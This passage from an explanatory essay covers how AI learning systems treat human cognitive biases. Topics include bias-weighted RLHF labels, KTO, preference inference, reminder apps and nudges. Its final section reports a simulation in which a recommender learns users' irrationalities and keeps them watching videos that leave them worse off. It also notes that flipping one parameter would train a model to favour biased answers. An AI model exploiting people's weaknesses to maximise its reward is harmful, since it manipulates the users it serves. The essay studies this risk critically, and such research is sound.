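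Calm is also a context, so asking people in a calm moment is not a neutral solution. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had workers choose a snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, whatever the delivery time. The choice made after lunch is not necessarily more trustworthy. If the snack will arrive in the late afternoon, the hungry worker may have a better idea of how much they will enjoy a chocolate bar, while the worker who has just eaten may better predict how they will feel about it afterwards.

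## What happens when learning systems correct or keep human deviations?

A company that trains a chatbot on human feedback collects many labels, each recording which of two answers a person preferred. It can't ask everyone why they chose as they did, so it has to decide in advance how to treat labels that may reflect a bias. Researchers have tried both giving these labels less weight and building the deviation into the model of what people value.

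### Giving suspect labels less weight

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Tiffany Horter and colleagues start from the Boltzmann model but give each label its own β. A second language model acts as a judge. It receives the question, both answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The label's β is then

β = 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

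where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a label with D = 0.3 had a β of 0.95 and a label with D = 0.5 had a β of 0.05.

Suppose three people fall for a bias and a fourth avoids it, and the judge gives each biased label a D of 0.5 and the unbiased label a D of 0.3. If the reward model starts with no preference between the two answers, each label pulls it in proportion to that label's β. The three biased labels have a combined pull of 0.14, against 0.95 for the unbiased one, so the model learns to prefer the unbiased answer. If every label had the same β, whatever its value, the biased labels would have three times the pull of the unbiased one, and the model would learn to prefer the biased answer.

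The judge has to rate the person's choice, not just the question. In the Linda problem, people read about a politically active woman, and most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. An answer that avoids this mistake is a particularly useful label, and a system that distrusted every answer to the question would waste it. On a small set of questions, a version that rated only the choice produced the right answer 54.6% of the time, compared with 9.4% for a version that rated only the question, which was about the same as a fixed β.

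The main experiment used about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 cognitive biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each case to two answers, the least biased and the most biased by the dataset's measure, and marked the most biased one as preferred three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small language model. The fine-tuned model gave the least biased answer in 67.6% of cases, compared with 42.4% before fine-tuning. Models trained on the same labels with a fixed or random β gave it in about 2% of cases. The researchers also varied the share of biased labels.

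| Biased labels per unbiased label | Benchmark answers, fixed β of 1 | Benchmark answers, β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The gain over the fixed β is very large, but the gain over the untuned model is harder to interpret. Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so the untuned model did worse than chance. The fine-tuning also rewarded replies in the required form, so some of the improvement may come from learning to answer "A" or "B". On the smaller set, with only 21 test questions, the gain over the untuned model was 8.3 percentage points and not statistically significant.

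The correction worked only where the judge could recognise the bias. Compared with a fixed β, the model's accuracy rose by over 80 points on the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by a point at most on the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also had to use 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge's scores pointed the wrong way, and reverse those scores.

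The researchers wrote the labels themselves instead of using human annotators, and they counted every deviation as an error from the start. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can ignore labels already classified as mistakes if a judge can spot them, but not that the classification was right. Suppose annotators prefer a chatbot that advises taking $100 now over one that advises waiting ten days for $130. A judge looking for present bias would lower β for all of them, including those who had good reason to doubt that the $130 would be paid.

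Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism. They respond that they reinterpret people's feedback only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have found less rational choices. They add that heuristics help people decide quickly, while language models don't face the same limits of time and resources and so need not inherit those heuristics. This is a good argument about shortcuts that only save effort, but it doesn't cover a rule that predicts well because data are scarce, or a choice that reflects a taste. Experiments that establish a deviation also often leave open whether it is an error, as the dispute over probability weighting shows.

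### Building a deviation into the objective

Horter and colleagues list people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains among the distortions that can enter feedback. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) treat the same tendency as part of the value that a model should maximise. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is based on prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, each extra dollar matters less the further the outcome is from that point, and losses count for more than gains. By Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 median estimates, losing $100 feels as bad as winning $251 feels good.

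KTO needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer, not a comparison between two. Let r be the logarithm of how many times likelier the model has become to give answer y to prompt x since training began:

r = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers that the model now gives. The value of an answer is

v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) if people marked it as good

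v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) if people marked it as bad

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and training minimises the average of λ − v, using λ_D for good answers and λ_U for bad ones. Here β has nothing to do with how reliably people choose. It sets how quickly the value levels off. With β = 0.1 and λ_D = 1, a good answer has a value of 0.50 at the reference point, 0.88 when r is 20 above it and 0.98 when r is 40 above it, so the second 20 adds about a quarter as much as the first.

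KTO is usually compared with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. The largest gain was in school mathematics, where replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score from 40.0% to 53.5%. The score was still 50.0% when KTO used only one answer from each pair. In another test, KTO did better than DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and gave the rest about 13 times as much weight.

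Some of the evidence fits the psychological reading. Removing the reference point lowered the mathematics score by 4.0 points, and replacing the S-shaped value function with one that is concave everywhere, as in DPO, lowered it by 11.0. But the S shape also has a statistical advantage that doesn't depend on how people value anything. Where the curve is nearly flat, a label has little influence on the model. If someone has marked an answer as good and r is 40 below the reference point, the label has only 7% of the influence it would have at the reference point. Many labels that conflict so strongly with the model are probably mistakes, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that ignoring them partly explains KTO's success.

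The standard version of KTO also leaves out loss aversion, the best-known feature of prospect theory. By default, λ_D and λ_U, the weights on good and bad answers, are both 1. The recommended settings give good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of bad ones, after adjusting for the number of each. When Ethayarajh and colleagues instead gave bad answers twice the weight of good ones, the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. They expect that more weight on bad answers might help where avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic language. KTO also omits probability weighting, because people never see the full range of answers a model might give. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that a value function for money gambles is almost certainly different from the way people judge text.

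So the gain is evidence that the shape of the loss function works, but not that it works because it resembles human psychology. A mathematics test could hardly show that, since it measures whether the model's answers are correct, not how much people value them. A direct test would measure how each person's approval of text rises and falls around a reference point, then check whether a loss function using that person's curve serves them better.

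Later papers mostly credit KTO with practical advantages. *MR-Align* (2025), on training reasoning models to be factual, describes it as robust to unequal numbers of good and bad labels, and *SLIME* (2026) repeats that it can match DPO without paired data. *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) gives a reason for caution about copying loss aversion. It multiplied the losses in a trading program's reward. Multipliers of 1.5 and 2 did not consistently improve the program's returns, and 2.5 and 3 made them worse.

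KTO also does not protect against a bias that most annotators share. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, when labels contradict each other and λ_D equals λ_U, KTO makes the majority's answer relatively more likely. If there were three biased labels for each unbiased one, KTO would favor the biased answer.

### Deviations that reveal preferences

A learner that has the right model of a deviation can use it as evidence of what a person wants. Chan and colleagues showed this in 2021 with simulated people whose true rewards they knew. Perfectly rational behaviour can leave a person's goals unclear, because the same action may be best for many different goals. Suppose coffee is better than tea by one unit of reward for one person and by three units for another. If both always choose the better option, their orders are identical. If both choose noisily, with β = 1, the first orders coffee 73%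 of the time and the second 95%, so an observer can tell them apart.

Short-sightedness can have the same effect. In one of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a driver with one of four possible sets of preferences had to merge into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. The three-step driver's behaviour provided about half the information needed to identify their preferences, while the seven-step driver's provided almost none.

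Chan and colleagues compared eight types of irrationality with rational planning in random environments. All but one, a version of prospect theory, improved inference at some strength. Knowing the type of deviation but not its strength was often enough for the learner to beat the Boltzmann model, but in these simulations the learner was given the type in advance. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues had tried to learn people's biases from data. Chan and colleagues describe the benefit as very limited, and Shah's group blamed the brittleness of their neural network.

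This is a reason to keep a deviation in the model of the person even if a helper will later correct for it. A system that deleted every short-sighted choice from its data would lose the choices that show how much the driver cares about speed.

### When a more accurate model gives worse help

Modelling a deviation correctly doesn't always lead to better help. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that sends reminders, such as a health app that encourages someone to do their physiotherapy. Each reminder makes the person less short-sighted for one step. The person discounts hyperbolically, and the program has to predict when they will give in to a distraction. Planning with a hyperbolic curve takes far more computation than planning with an exponential one, so Moore and colleagues asked whether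 the program could use an exponential curve instead.

They proposed discounting by the factor 1/(1 + k) at each step. The hyperbola falls by this factor over the first step, where it is steepest, so an exponential that falls by the same factor at every step never makes the person look more patient than they are. Suppose k = 1 per step, television is available immediately, and physiotherapy is worth 1 but is two steps away. The person values the physiotherapy at 1/3, so they need a reminder only if television is worth more than that. The program estimates their valuation as (1/2)² = 1/4, so it sends every necessary reminder, but also sends an unnecessary one when television is worth between 1/4 and 1/3.

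The older approximation, which treats the person as certain that the hazard rate is k, uses the factor e^(−k) and gives the physiotherapy a value of only 0.14. It also sends every necessary reminder, but it sends unnecessary ones whenever television is worth between 0.14 and 0.33. Moore and colleagues proved these results for simple environments, assuming that reminders are as effective as possible.

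They then simulated 1,000 random environments. When the program was told how the person's actions led to each outcome, the hyperbolic model did as well as a program with complete information. When the program had to learn this, the simpler exponential model helped people reach their goals more reliably, even though the simulated people discounted hyperbolically. The hyperbolic model predicted their valuations more accurately on average, but its few mistakes more often led it to withhold a reminder the person needed. Missing a needed reminder does more harm than sending an extra one, so a less accurate model that errs towards sending reminders can help people more.

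The result doesn't address the usual worry about hyperbolic discounting, which is that people reverse their preferences. The simulated people didn't do so, because the model left out replanning. Moore and colleagues note that a program would need to represent replanning before it could offer people ways to commit themselves in advance, and they don't know whether an exponential model would be good enough for that. In *Delta Matters*, Akagi and Kurashima use the quasi-hyperbolic curve in a tractable model of people whose plans and actions diverge, aiming to design interventions for them. Moore and colleagues also assumed that the physiotherapy was the right goal, which a real app would have to establish.

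### Help that leaves the choice with the person

While a reminder changes how a person weighs the future, other kinds of help change how much effort a good decision takes. In 2023, Callaway, Mathew Hardy and Griffiths developed a theory of this that treats a nudge as a change to the problem of how to decide. For example, a resource-rational saver won't look up the fees of several pension funds if doing so takes effort worth $30 and would improve their choice by $20 on average. If the provider prints the fees on the first page, so that reading them takes effort worth only $2, the same saver will read them and choose accordingly. The provider can do this without deciding whether the saver should prefer low fees to ethical investments.

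Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths showed that this approach could account for the effects of default options, suggested alternatives and highlighted information. They tested its predictions in experiments that recorded which pieces of information people looked at before choosing. They also computed which nudge would help most, given how people with limited cognitive resources would respond to it. These optimal nudges improved people's decisions more than nudges based on intuitive rules did. In an experiment, the designer knows what each option is worth, but someone who highlights one feature of a real pension has to guess which features matter to the saver.

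Lieder and colleagues took a similar approach to procrastination in 2019, giving people points that align an action's immediate reward with its long-run value. Suppose a student has three hours to fill in a three-page grant application. Each page takes an hour and is unpleasant, which counts as −5, and finishing all three is worth 40. An hour of television is worth 2. The application is worth 25 overall and three hours of television only 6, but a student who looks just one hour ahead compares −5 with 2 and turns on the television.

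The points for an action are the value of the situation it leads to minus the value of the situation before it. At the start, the best plan is worth 25. After one page, the rest of the plan is worth 30, so the student earns 5 points for that page. After an hour of television, there is too little time left to finish, and the best remaining plan is two more hours of television, worth 4, so the student loses 21 points. Points and feelings together come to 0 for the first page and −19 for the hour of television. The short-sighted student therefore chooses as a far-sighted one would, provided that a point matters as much to them as a unit of enjoyment.

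These points don't change which overall plan is best. They add up to −25 whatever the student does over the three hours, because each gain in one hour raises the level from which the next hour starts. Badly designed rewards lack this property. An app that gave 5 points for every page and never deducted any could encourage a student to fill in pages of applications they didn't intend to send.

In four increasingly realistic experiments, Lieder and colleagues found that such incentives helped people make better decisions faster and procrastinate less. People could still ignore the points. But calculating the points requires a figure for how much the finished application is worth to the student. If a university supplied its own figure, the points would make the student pursue the university's goals more efficiently.

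### Using a bias against the person who has it

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that an AI system is more dangerous if it knows people's irrationalities than if it knows their values. A system that knows only people's irrationalities can achieve its goals without giving them anything, but it would have to offer them something they want if it knew only their values.

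They illustrate this with a simulated service that recommends one video a day out of 1,000 and earns a reward whenever the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that matter to the user's preferences, such as its genre, and five that play on irrationalities, such as its use of cliffhangers. The user watches to the end with probability

P = e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user gets a benefit of 10 − 100Δ_R² from watching, compared with doing something else. Suppose one video has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.70. The user would gain 5 from it but would finish it only 47% of the time. Another has Δ_R² = 0.15 and Δ_p² = 0.10. The user would lose 5 by watching it, but would finish it 78% of the time, so the service recommends it.

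In the full simulation, a service with complete knowledge of the user got them to finish about 77% of its videos but left them worse off, with an average benefit of about −2.4. A service that used the same knowledge to pick the video the user would like best got them to finish only about 46%, with an average benefit of about +3. A service that began with only the user's preferences and one that began with only their irrationalities kept people watching equally well, but the first did less harm.

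Gorman and Armstrong conclude that developers should have systems learn values directly, rather than learn biases first and then deduce values from behaviour. Their simulation only partly supports this. The service that started out knowing people's preferences learned their irrationalities from what they watched, and its recommendations grew worse for them over time, so withholding knowledge of the irrationalities only delayed the harm. Two other services both had complete knowledge of people. One left them with an average benefit of about −2.4, while the other helped them because its goal was to please them rather than to keep them watching.

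Their advice is also hard to follow. Armstrong and Mindermann had already shown that a system can't infer values from behaviour without assumptions about how people go wrong. Gorman and Armstrong accept that people would have to supply such assumptions, which are too numerous to write out by hand. A developer who supplies them also tells the system something about how to exploit people. In Horter and colleagues' method, for example, the judge's scores lower the weight of labels that look biased. Reversing the sign of k would raise their weight, and the same training would then teach a model to give people the answers their biases favour.
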